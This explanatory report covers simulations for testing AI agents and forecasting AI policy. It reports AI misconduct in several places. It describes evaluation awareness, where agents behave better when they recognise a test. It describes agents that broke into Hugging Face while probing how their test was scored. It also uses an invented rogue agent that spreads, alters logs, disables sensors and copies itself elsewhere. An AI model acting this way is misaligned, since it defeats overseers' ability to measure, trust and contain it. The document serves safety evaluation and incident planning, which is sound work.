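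Replaying the work of a coding agent is harder because it may use tools hundreds of times, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had a language model write the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulation had a copy of the original code, records of earlier tool responses and other aids, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. But the model under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might notice differences that the judge missed.

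OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't use private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. A regulator without access to a developer's records could get a rough estimate this way, at least for chatbots.

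### Agents that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will appear safer than it is.

Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, and breaks one in 5% of tasks when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of simulated tasks as tests, evaluators will see violations in 0.05% of simulated tasks. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its violation rate after release will be 4.75%, which is 95 times as high. Running more simulated tasks would make the evaluators' estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate after release.

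Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They showed it records of its own earlier work and asked which kind each one was:

| Source of the record | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Six groups of standard tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The judge often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model may also identify a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the problems from a mathematics competition as tests, but its written reasoning while solving them never mentioned a safety test. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in replays. These figures cover only written reasoning, so they may miss some awareness.

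Agents don't always behave better when they recognise a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. An agent might also take risks in a simulation that it would avoid if real money were at stake.

Replaying conversations seems to make a simulation look less like a test, at least for GPT-5.2 as a chatbot. But even a real deployment can look like a test to a shopkeeping agent. Customers at AI companies tried to trick Andon Labs' agents several times a day. Andon Labs says it may choose more ordinary locations if its agents become aware of how unusual their situation is.

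### Rare failures need many runs

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss a rare failure. If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. At that rate, an agent would still fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 tasks. With only five runs, as in Vending-Bench, the approximation is too rough. The exact bound is 45%, so five runs without a failure would not rule out an agent that fails almost half the time.

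The runs also have to be independent. If evaluators repeat each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, they have 30 independent observations rather than 300, and the bound is almost 10%. Similarly, the 100 customers in one run of Magentic Marketplace don't count as 100 independent runs, because they share businesses and can affect one another.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. If the customers in 300 clean runs were silent, the runs provide no bound for customers who haggle. They also provide no bound for real use if the agent recognised the runs as tests.

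Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Replaying 1 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. They suggest sampling more of the dangerous cases and then correcting for how rare they are in real use.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 tries to defraud a shop's AI agent, and only these customers can trigger a certain failure. In 300 simulations with customers drawn at random, the agent would probably never meet a fraudster. If evaluators instead run 300 simulations with a fraudster in each and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for fraudsters and 0.001% for customers as a whole. To calculate this, the evaluators must know what kind of customer causes the failure and how common such customers are. If word spreads that the shop uses an AI agent and one customer in 20 starts trying to defraud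 it, the bound for customers as a whole rises fiftyfold, to 0.05%.

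## Can simulations forecast what an AI policy will do?

OpenAI could check its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour because it had records of what the model did after release. Forecasts about AI laws are harder to check because governments pass few of them and the effects can take years to appear. Existing tests suggest that language models can predict some narrow facts about a policy, such as whether it will help or harm a particular industry. There is no good evidence yet that any simulation can forecast how large an AI law's effects will be.

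### What makes a forecast testable

The forecast "The audit law will make AI safer" is hard to prove wrong because it has no deadline and people disagree about what "safer" means. A testable forecast would be "At least four of the five largest developers will publish an outside audit by 31 December 2027." The forecaster also has to settle in advance what counts as an outside audit and who decides doubtful cases.

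Even a correct forecast may show no skill. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, counted 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 had become law. Someone who predicts that every bill will fail is right about 97.5% of them without reading any. A forecasting method has to beat simple baselines like this one. Balanced accuracy makes the comparison fairer by giving both outcomes equal weight:

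balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of enacted bills predicted to pass + share of failed bills predicted to fail)

Always predicting failure gets every failed bill right and every enacted bill wrong, so it scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

The outcome being predicted must also be absent from the model's training data. A statistical model uses only the data its builders supply, but a language model's training data may include text about a 2024 law, so its "prediction" could be recalled from that text. Forecasting events that haven't happened yet avoids this problem.

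### Testing language models on past AI policies

GPS-Bench, which Le and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether AI systems can predict the effects of past AI policies. It contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy instruments. For 679 cases, human annotators recorded whom the policy affected, what those actors did, and whether the policy helped or harmed them. A language model labelled another 4,235 records, mainly for training. Training cases date from before 2024 and test cases from 2024 onwards.

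The benchmark scores predictions of whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each of them. Predicting which actors a policy affects can be difficult because they often include some that aren't named in its text. For example, the October 2022 US export controls on advanced AI chips affected foreign makers of chip-manufacturing tools.

For the second prediction, the score is

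F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the actors named by the model that the policy really affected, and R is the share of affected actors that the model named. A typical policy affects about 5 of the 34. A model that names all 34 has P = 0.15 and R = 1, so its F1 is about 0.26. For the third prediction, Le and colleagues calculate F1 separately for "helps" and "harms" and average the two.

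The main results come from GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model whose training data officially ends in September 2021:

| Prediction | Method | Score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pass? | Reads the bill | 0.80 | 0.86, from the jurisdiction alone |
| Does it pass? | Reads the bill and the events before it | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Whom does it affect? | Considers all actors together | 0.39 | 0.26, from naming everyone |
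| Whom does it affect? | One agent per actor, answering alone | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Does it help or harm them? | Considers all actors together | 0.77 | 0.39, from always giving the commoner answer |
| Does it help or harm them? | One agent per actor, answering alone | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Does it help or harm them? | One agent per actor, revising after seeing the others' answers | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The high scores for predicting passage mostly reflect where a measure comes from. US federal bills usually fail, while many of the other measures in the collection passed. Le and colleagues also found that their own summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills. Language models given only the titles of 329 US bills scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than chance.

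Splitting the reasoning among agents made the predictions worse. An agent playing a single actor tends to say that a new bill affects it when told about the bill, so the agents' combined predictions were no better than listing every actor as affected. Judging whom a bill helps or harms also requires considering the actors together, because a rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators.

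Letting the agents talk to each other helped little. Three rounds of messages raised the score for help and harm to 0.70, still below the 0.77 for considering all actors together. In a separate test on 20 bills, none of three styles of discussion beat agents that answered alone. Agents mostly wrote to others who already agreed with them. In one simulation of the chip export controls, they sent 270 messages and no agent changed its position.

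Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked better. Le and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on past policies, and its score for help and harm rose from 0.60 to 0.72 on human-annotated cases. The 0.72 is not comparable with the 0.77 in the table, which came from different cases. On a third, larger test set, the fine-tuned model scored 0.85, while two much larger models without fine-tuning scored 0.56 and 0.67. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some of the answers in that test set and many of the training labels, so the small model may partly have learned to label cases as Claude does. The fine-tuned model still judged help and harm for one actor at a time, which suggests that training on past cases improved it, rather than a better arrangement of agents.

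Regulators also need to know much more than the direction of a policy's effect, but GPS-Bench doesn't score the size of the effect or the chain of events that leads to it. In one simulation of a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, the agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other. In reality, both companies contributed, but they made separate commitments alongside four other firms. No score reflects the simulation's error about how the companies would take part.

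An agent-based simulation depends most on predicting what actors do, and the models did this badly. In a separate test, they chose each actor's public responses from 15 options, such as lobbying, suing or complying, or answered that the actor took no public action. The best model had an F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". That model recognised only about 1% of the cases in which an actor had taken no public action.

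The models' training data may also have included some of the answers. When asked directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later, GPT-3.5 got four right, despite its official cutoff in 2021, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. Evaluators therefore face an awkward choice, because the strongest models are also the most likely to have been trained on the answers. Le and colleagues have recorded 68 forecasts about pending measures and will score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Those results should be more informative than any of the passage scores so far.

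### A model of the whole Austrian economy

The most encouraging example of forecasting with an agent-based model comes from economics. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulated Austria with one agent for each of its 8.8 million inhabitants and more than half a million businesses. The firms belong to 62 industries, and they hire, borrow, trade and sometimes go bankrupt. For each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019, the modellers set the simulation to match the real economy, simulated up to three years ahead 500 times, averaged the runs and compared the forecast with what had happened.

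Their measure of error was the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

One benchmark was a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts eight economic variables from their values in the previous quarter. The agent-based model's GDP forecast error was 13% larger than the autoregression's one quarter ahead, 26% smaller a year ahead and 49% smaller three years ahead, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A more refined statistical model cut the three-year error by 65%.

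Poledna and colleagues also compared their model, which simulates millions of people, with a single equation that predicts GDP growth from the previous quarter's growth alone. At every horizon, the two models' errors for GDP were within 6% of each other. A standard economic model of the kind central banks use did about equally well. The simulation's accuracy is still an achievement, because earlier agent-based models of whole economies could not compete with standard models. Unlike the single equation, the simulation also gives results for each industry and can represent events such as a COVID-19 lockdown.

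Other researchers have extended the approach to 38 countries, according to *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024). In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, none of the models predicted investment well.

Poledna and colleagues needed an unusual amount of data: the census, counts of businesses, government and national accounts, and input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) argues that the tables matter more than the agents' rules, because a very different model with similar tables forecast Austrian GDP about as well. This is weak evidence, since a single equation that uses no tables also does about as well.

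The test was also easier than forecasting in real time. Poledna and colleagues used revised statistics, and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late. A forecaster in 2012 would have had older and rougher figures.

An equivalent model of AI policy would need regular data on which firms use which AI systems, how much developers spend on safety testing and how often the systems fail. Le and colleagues instead had to build their actors from votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures, which record little of what organisations negotiate in private.

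### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models have done better at predicting the results of experiments, where researchers compare people who receive a treatment with similar people who don't. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, but they were systematically too large. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. For example, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3.

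Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report that models predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but had more difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Combinations of causes are even harder to predict. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues replicated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. Forecasting whether audits work better alongside compulsory insurance requires predicting an interaction.

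Training on past cases helps, as it did in GPS-Bench. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on data from 210 experiments, and its predictions for unseen studies came 26% closer to people's actual responses. But in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) warn that models trained to predict behaviour can fail badly under conditions unlike those in their training data, sometimes predicting the reverse of the true relationship. They found that standard validation techniques don't detect these failures.

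Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took the most care to rule out models remembering the results. She gave language models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results, using only papers whose findings appeared after each model's training data ended. The models had no internet access and had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the sample, although they recognised some results that Vivalt had already excluded.

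On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If half of a group normally buys a product, that is an error of between 2 and 3 percentage points in predicting how much a treatment changes the share who buy it. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

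These questions may have been unusually easy. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but only 1,459 passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the papers reported no clear matching number. She also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict.

The models in Vivalt's study answered without simulating anyone, and GPT-4's simulated survey respondents never interacted. The results therefore support using language models to predict how individuals react to a specific change, but a law also changes what everyone else does. If one firm in a trial has to audit its AI system, the price of audits stays the same, but if every firm has to, auditors may raise their fees or run out of staff.

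### Few comparable cases

People need a forecasting method's record on many similar cases to know how far to trust it. Few AI laws have been in force long enough to provide one, so nobody knows how often a method will be wrong about them. Le and colleagues wanted to test predictions of whether measures would pass, without the outcomes appearing in the model's training data. They found only three measures that had clearly failed after GPT-3.5's training cutoff, and coin flips would classify all three correctly one time in eight.

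The best argument for using simulations to forecast an AI policy's effects is that AI policies resemble older policies. A rule that requires domestic data centres to report large training runs may push developers abroad, much as export controls can push trade through countries that don't apply them. When Le and colleagues showed a language model examples from other fields, its accuracy at identifying how an AI policy fails rose from 0.75 to 0.83. However, the data set had only 57 cases, which the researchers labelled themselves. Older cases seem useful for recognising how a policy might fail, but they are much less useful for estimating how often an AI policy will fail that way.

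### Actors who respond to the rule and to the forecast

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of models fitted to past data for choosing new policies. People's past behaviour depended partly on the rules at the time, and a new rule gives them reasons to behave differently. A relationship that held for decades can therefore stop holding as soon as a government relies on it. Suppose developers that run more safety tests have had fewer incidents. If a regulator then requires 100 tests, developers might run 100 cheap ones, and the number of incidents would stay the same.

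The Austrian model's good forecasts under stable rules are little evidence that it would forecast well after a major reform. Poledna and colleagues held constant the settings that came from laws and financial regulations, because those rules did not change during the period.

The agents in agent-based models make decisions and can adapt. The agents in the Austrian model update their expectations of growth and inflation every quarter, and a simulated AI developer could look for the cheapest test that satisfies a new law. This answers Lucas's critique only if the way agents decide stays the same when the law changes. Modellers can check that by calibrating a simulation on data from before a past reform and comparing its forecast with what followed.

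A published forecast can also change behaviour. Without a forecast, only one of the five developers with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 stops safety testing. Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast of how many will stop, and each developer treats that number as the number of rivals that have already stopped. A forecast of one comes true because only the developer with threshold 0 stops. A forecast of five also comes true because five meets every threshold. The regulator would seem to have predicted the outcome, although publishing the forecast caused the other four developers to stop.

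Forecasters can look for a number that stays correct after they publish it, but in this case two numbers do, and they have opposite consequences. A safer way to test a method is to seal the forecast until the outcome is known. But a sealed forecast can't warn anyone, so a regulator may have to choose between testing its forecasts and using them to warn people.

### AI systems that change during the forecast

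A law's effects depend on what AI systems can do and what they cost. Both may change a great deal before the date being forecast, so a method that worked for earlier systems may fail for later ones.

Le and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown roughly tenfold a year. If a law applied to any system trained with more computing power than today's largest, then at that pace the leading developer would be using 100 times the limit in two years, and a rival using a twentieth as much would be at five times the limit. A forecast that the law would affect almost nobody could therefore be badly wrong by the third year, even if it was right in the first.

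Forecasters can reduce the problem by looking less far ahead. Even for Austria's relatively stable economy, the agent-based model's error for GDP grew from about 0.5% one quarter ahead to about 3% after three years. Forecasters can also make separate forecasts for different levels of AI capability. For example, they could predict the effects of an audit law if AI agents can complete a month-long software project by 2028, and its effects if they can't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, which leaves fewer results to add to an already short track record. If nobody can put probabilities on the conditions, the exercise is close to what Bankes called exploratory modelling.

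### The policy nobody adopted

The effect of a policy is

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

where Y₁ is the outcome with the policy and Y₀ is the outcome without it. People only ever observe one of the two, so nobody can directly score a forecast of the difference.

Suppose one forecaster predicts 80 AI incidents with an audit law and 100 without it, while another predicts 80 either way. The law passes and 80 incidents occur. Both forecasters correctly predicted the only outcome anyone could observe, but they disagree about whether the law reduced incidents.

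Le and colleagues had a similar problem when they changed the facts of past cases. One case was a bill to license advanced AI, which a governor had vetoed. Their model gave it an 82% chance of adoption if it came a week after a catastrophic AI attack. This suggests that the model wasn't just recalling the veto, but the 82% estimate can't be checked because the attack never happened.

Experiments largely solve the problem because researchers observe a treated and an untreated group at the same time. Nearly all of the studies in Vivalt's sample assigned people or groups at random, so the untreated group's average outcome was a good estimate of Y₀. The two exceptions, on banning phones in schools and on restricting the use of food benefits to buy sugary drinks, compared changes over time in places with and without the policy. With this method, if incidents fall from 100 to 80 in a state with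 an audit law and from 100 to 90 in a similar state without one, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 10 incidents.

Governments could do the same for some AI rules, for example by auditing randomly chosen groups of firms first. The method fails if the groups affect each other. A developer that sells the same system everywhere may make it safer for all its customers after one state passes a law, and comparing states would then show no effect. A national licensing scheme that covers a handful of developers may have no suitable comparison.

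### Questions narrow enough to forecast

Simulation is most promising for forecasting questions that come up often, have clear answers within a year or so and involve few steps between the policy and the outcome. One example is whether a state's legislature will pass a given AI bill this session. The test is whether the simulation's forecast is more accurate than one based on that state's usual rate of passing similar bills.

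Language models can also help predict which industries will call a bill harmful. Much of the evidence behind GPS-Bench's labels for help and harm comes from analyses by law firms, think tanks and news organisations, so a model that scores well may be better at predicting expert opinion than actual profits or losses. Such predictions may still help a government decide whom to consult.

Forecasts also look feasible for rules that act directly on individual users, such as requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. Researchers can test such a rule in a randomised trial before it becomes law, and a language model can predict the trial's result. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the models are least certain and an answer could change a decision. A regulator with ten possible wordings for a disclosure and money for three trials could use this approach to choose which three to test.

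Where official statistics exist, a simulation could forecast the share of firms that will report using AI next quarter, with this quarter's share as the baseline. It is harder to forecast how many of those firms a new liability law would deter from using AI, but a regulator could start by comparing states that adopt such a law at different times.

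## How can a simulation prepare people for events nobody predicted?

A company may have to stop a rogue AI agent before anyone can forecast how such an agent will behave. Its staff can still use a simulation to find where their response plan would fail, and then improve the plan. Robust decision making does this systematically, by searching for plans that do acceptably well across many futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) demonstrated the method at RAND. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes its aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions.

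Analysts begin by listing the plans people could choose, the uncertainties outside their control and the measures for judging the results. They also need a model of how plans and uncertainties lead to results, and a simulation can serve as that model. They run each plan in hundreds to millions of different futures, look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, revise the plan and test it again.

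### Three plans for a rogue agent

In an invented incident, a rogue agent has taken over one computer system, and the number of affected systems doubles every 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours. Nobody knows which. If the number doubles every d hours, then after t hours it is

N = 2^(t/d)

This is an average, so it can include fractions of a system. Each system affected by the time responders stop the spread costs the company 1 unit. The company is considering three plans:

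- **Plan A** contains the agent at hour 8, at no extra cost.
- **Plan B** shuts everything down at hour 2, which costs 20 units in lost business.
- **Plan C** spends 5 units on monitoring. If at least four systems are affected at hour 2, the company shuts everything down for 20 units. Otherwise, it contains the agent at hour 8.

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best available plan for that future. The table shows each plan's cost, with its regret in brackets.

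| Plan | Doubles every hour | Every 2 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 8 hours | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 (232) | 16 (0) | 4 (0) | 2 (0) | 232 |
| B | 24 (0) | 22 (6) | 21.4 (17.4) | 21.2 (19.2) | 19.2 |
| C | 29 (5) | 21 (5) | 9 (5) | 7 (5) | 5 |

The choice depends on what the company means by "robust". Plan A is cheapest in three of the four futures, Plan B has the lowest worst-case cost, and Plan C has the smallest maximum regret.

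Probabilities still matter. Suppose the company can't afford monitoring and has to choose between A and B. If the three slower futures are equally likely, Plan A saves an average of 14.2 units in them, but it costs 232 more than Plan B in the fastest. Plan B therefore has the lower expected cost if the probability p of the fastest future satisfies

232p > 14.2(1 − p)

which means p has to be more than about 6%. If Plan C is also available, it has the lowest expected cost whenever p is between about 2% and 65%. Two managers who put the probability at 10% and 50% would disagree about the danger but could agree on Plan C.

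Four futures are too few to test Plan C properly. Trying every doubling time from 1 to 8 hours in steps of 0.1 gives 71 futures, and the plan does badly in some of them. If the number of affected systems doubles every 1.1 hours, it is about 3.5 at hour 2, which is too low to trigger the shutdown, and about 155 by hour 8. Plan C then costs about 160 units, compared with 23.5 for Plan B.

The company can fix this by shutting down whenever more than two systems are affected at hour 2. The change leaves Plan C's costs in the original four futures the same and reduces its largest regret across all 71 futures from 136 to about 9.

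An agent-based simulation would replace the doubling formula with responders, managers and AI agents who affect one another. Random draws would then affect the costs too, so each future would have to be run with several seeds. Testing three plans in 1,000 futures with 20 seeds each takes 60,000 runs. That is manageable if the agents follow simple rules, but it could be very expensive if a language model makes every decision.

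### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

Plan C's weakness was easy to find because only the doubling time varied. When dozens of factors vary, analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a simple set of conditions that covers most of the futures in which a plan fails and few of those in which it succeeds.

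Suppose that under Plan A, containment could come at hour 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12, and the doubling time could be any whole number of hours from 1 to 8. Together these give 40 possible futures. The company counts the plan as a failure in any future where at least 32 systems are affected, which happens in six of the 40.

PRIM starts with all 40 futures and tests the effect of removing those with the shortest doubling time, the longest doubling time, the earliest containment or the latest containment. It removes whichever group leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats. The table shows some of the steps.

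| Remaining futures | Number | Failures | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Containment at hour 6 or later | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Containment at hour 6 or later, doubling time of 4 hours or less | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Containment at hour 6 or later, doubling time of 2 hours or less | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Containment at hour 6 or later, doubling time of 1 hour | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The last row contains only failures but misses two of the six. The row above it includes all six failures and two successes, so it is probably more useful for planning. From that row, the company can see that Plan A is at risk of failing if the number of affected systems doubles every two hours or faster and containment takes six hours or more. The method is called "patient" because it removes only a few futures at a time, often about 5% of those remaining in a large data set.

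Lempert and colleagues instead had a computer search for ways a policy could fail, using a simple model of the 21st-century world economy and environment, divided into a rich North and a poorer South. One policy, which kept pollution per unit of economic output from rising after 2010, looked robust at first. They then searched for its worst future, starting from 500 random points. In the future they found, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had historically, and the policy ruined the South's economy.

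Lempert and colleagues revised the policy so that governments would relax the target if meeting it cost more than 1% of economic output. They tested the new version in 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51. In the worst future, people's health was extremely sensitive to environmental damage, and unchecked pollution led to repeated epidemics.

They then calculated how likely those 51 futures would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of almost a fifth. The 6% threshold between Plans A and B comes from the same kind of calculation. Policymakers can discuss whether a probability is above a threshold without agreeing on its exact value.

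Robust decision making also works with agent-based models. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert simulated firms choosing between energy technologies to compare a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies. All 1,611 of their simulated futures reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. A planner who had calibrated only one version of the model would not have seen this range.

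The combination had lower regret in most of the futures. The tax alone did better if new technologies spread easily or climate change did little damage. While writing their paper, the researchers ran a computer search for counterexamples and found none, though the search could only find ones that the model could represent.

### Signposts and prepared changes of plan

Plan C is adaptive because what the company does at hour 8 depends on what it learned at hour 2. *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) describes how to design such plans. A signpost is an observable event, chosen in advance, that triggers a prepared change of plan. Walker and colleagues separate the measurement (such as the number of affected systems) from the level that triggers a response (such as more than two).

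Dynamic adaptive planning has five steps:

1. **Define success.** Planners set their goals, note constraints such as money and law, and list possible actions.
2. **Choose an initial plan.** They also write down the conditions it needs in order to succeed.
3. **Protect the plan.** They act immediately against its weaknesses and prepare to use opportunities. If managers are hard to reach at night, for instance, the company can authorise the engineer on duty to order a shutdown. It can also restrict communication between its agents to make a fast spread less likely.
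4. **Set up monitoring.** They choose what to measure and what level will trigger a response.
5. **Prepare the responses.** They do the legal, technical and financial work in advance, so that nobody has to start it during an emergency.

The planners then put the plan into effect and watch the signposts. Some triggers lead to a small correction. If events undermine the plan's goals or basic assumptions, they reassess the whole plan.

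Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified case about Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One airline, KLM, operated more than half of the airport's flights and might have moved many of them to Paris after merging with Air France. A new runway would waste money if KLM left, but the airport could lose business if demand grew beyond its capacity. In the example, the airport uses its existing runways more efficiently and prepares designs for a new one, but builds it only if later conditions show that it is needed.

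A regulator could prepare an emergency order in the same way. If the five AI developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one more stops safety testing in each round. If the regulator learns that the first developer has stopped one round after it happens, and then needs another round to draft an order that makes the remaining developers keep testing, three will have stopped by the time the order is ready, compared with two if it had been drafted in advance.

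A signpost has to appear early enough for people to act, and it must not cause too many false alarms. This could be difficult in AI governance because companies and governments often keep the most important information secret. If the public learns about a dangerous capability only when a company releases it, it may be too late to use the prepared response. A regulator can require developers to report specific events, but it still has to check that the reports are complete.

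### Unexpected combinations and missing factors

Suppose the rogue agent shows no visible spread until hour 2, after which the number of affected systems doubles every half hour. At hour 2, Plan C's monitoring finds one affected system, so nobody orders a shutdown. By hour 8, after twelve doublings, 4,096 systems are affected, and Plan C costs 4,101 units. Lowering the trigger to more than two systems makes no difference. Plan B costs only 21 units because it doesn't wait for evidence.

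The company's model assumed that the number of affected systems doubles at a steady rate, so running it more often would not have produced this future. The model could already have shown that Plan C fails at a doubling time of 1.1 hours, but the company had not tested that value.

A computer is good at finding unexpected combinations of known factors. Staff may know that an agent can spread quickly, a manager may be asleep and a shutdown order can fail, but never have considered all three happening at once. Ten such factors with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. A fast simulation could run all of them, which is far more than any team could rehearse.

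If the model lacks a factor, people have to supply it. In September 2005, a programming error let a disease spread among players' characters in the online game World of Warcraft. Some players rushed to heal the sick, some isolated themselves and some spread the infection deliberately. Jonas, Echo and colleagues point out in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society* that standard epidemic models leave out such differences in behaviour. Varying the infection rate in one of those models would never have produced a player who wanted to infect others.

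Lempert and colleagues asked a panel of RAND experts to think of surprises that might make their revised policy fail. The panel suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and future generations who live in a virtual world and care about nothing that matters to people today. The researchers changed the model to include each one, and the policy still did well. With the breakthrough, though, a different policy became the better choice once the futures in which the revised policy failed were about five times as likely as the others, instead of nearly ten times.

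This is modest evidence of robustness. The panel had limited time, and the researchers represented surprises with simple changes, such as doubling the death rate from 2030 to 2050 for the epidemic. Lempert and colleagues acknowledged that with more time or a more flexible model, the experts could have found a surprise that defeated the policy. The model also left out education and public health, so the researchers could not test whether better health care would have prevented the epidemics in the policy's worst future.

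Planners can prepare for some factors they haven't identified by asking what would happen if part of the plan failed for any reason. Walker and colleagues call an assumption load-bearing if the plan can't succeed without it. Plan C assumes that the company can tell from the count at hour 2 how fast the agent is spreading. To test this assumption, the company can add futures in which the count is always one, whether because the agent is waiting, has altered the logs or has disabled a sensor. If the count stayed at one in the fastest of the original futures, Plan C would cost 261 units instead of 29.

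The company could repeat the count every half hour. It would then discover the delayed spread at hour 3 and stop it at a cost of 29 units, assuming the extra checks are free. But if the number doubles every four hours, the count will pass two by hour 4.5 and trigger an unnecessary shutdown, raising the cost from 9 units to about 27. The company has to decide whether protection against a delayed spread is worth the extra false alarms.

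Plan B instead assumes that a shutdown stops the agent. If the agent has already copied itself to another company's servers, the shutdown causes a loss of 20 units and the spread continues. A tabletop exercise may reveal this problem if someone asks who would call the other company. The planners can then add this possibility to the simulation and test their revised plan in thousands of futures.

Reassessing the whole plan works better for slow problems than for fast ones. An airport may have years to respond to the loss of an airline, but if the number of affected systems doubles every half hour, it quadruples during an hour-long meeting. For fast incidents, the company needs a default action that staff can take before they understand what is happening.

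### Proposals for AI governance

Several people have proposed using these methods for AI governance. One proposal is to build an agent-based model of developers, users and regulators and use it to test policies under a wide range of assumptions. Another, from 2026, would give think tanks an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Consultants would adapt the model to each think tank's work and help it choose signposts. The proposal's author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance and thought many think tanks might not have time for it.

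Jonas and colleagues are developing a simulation called Explore Policy. In one mode, users would change policies and see how different groups respond. In the other, they would choose an outcome, such as an AI system controlling more than half of the world's computing power, and have the program search for ways it could come about. This resembles the search for the future in which a policy performs worst. A path the program finds would be worth investigating, but it would not show that real governments or companies would behave that way.

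They argue that realistic simulations of society are nearly within reach, and cite LLM-driven agents that reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own when asked again. Answering a survey is very different from responding to a new law while everyone else responds too. Before anyone could rely on the paths Explore Policy finds, there would need to be evidence that its agents can reproduce that kind of behaviour.

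The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends a simpler test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. People who propose a policy should write a plausible story in which it improves the world, and keep asking what happens next and whether each actor is following its own interests. When the group tried this with an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development, it realised that the two countries would first need technology to verify the agreement, much of which didn't exist. It added an earlier programme to develop that technology.

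Stories and simulations could work well together. Writing a story can reveal a factor missing from a model, and once that factor is added, a computer can test policies against many more combinations of factors than a writer could. The AI Futures Project warns that people can become too attached to one scenario, and recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

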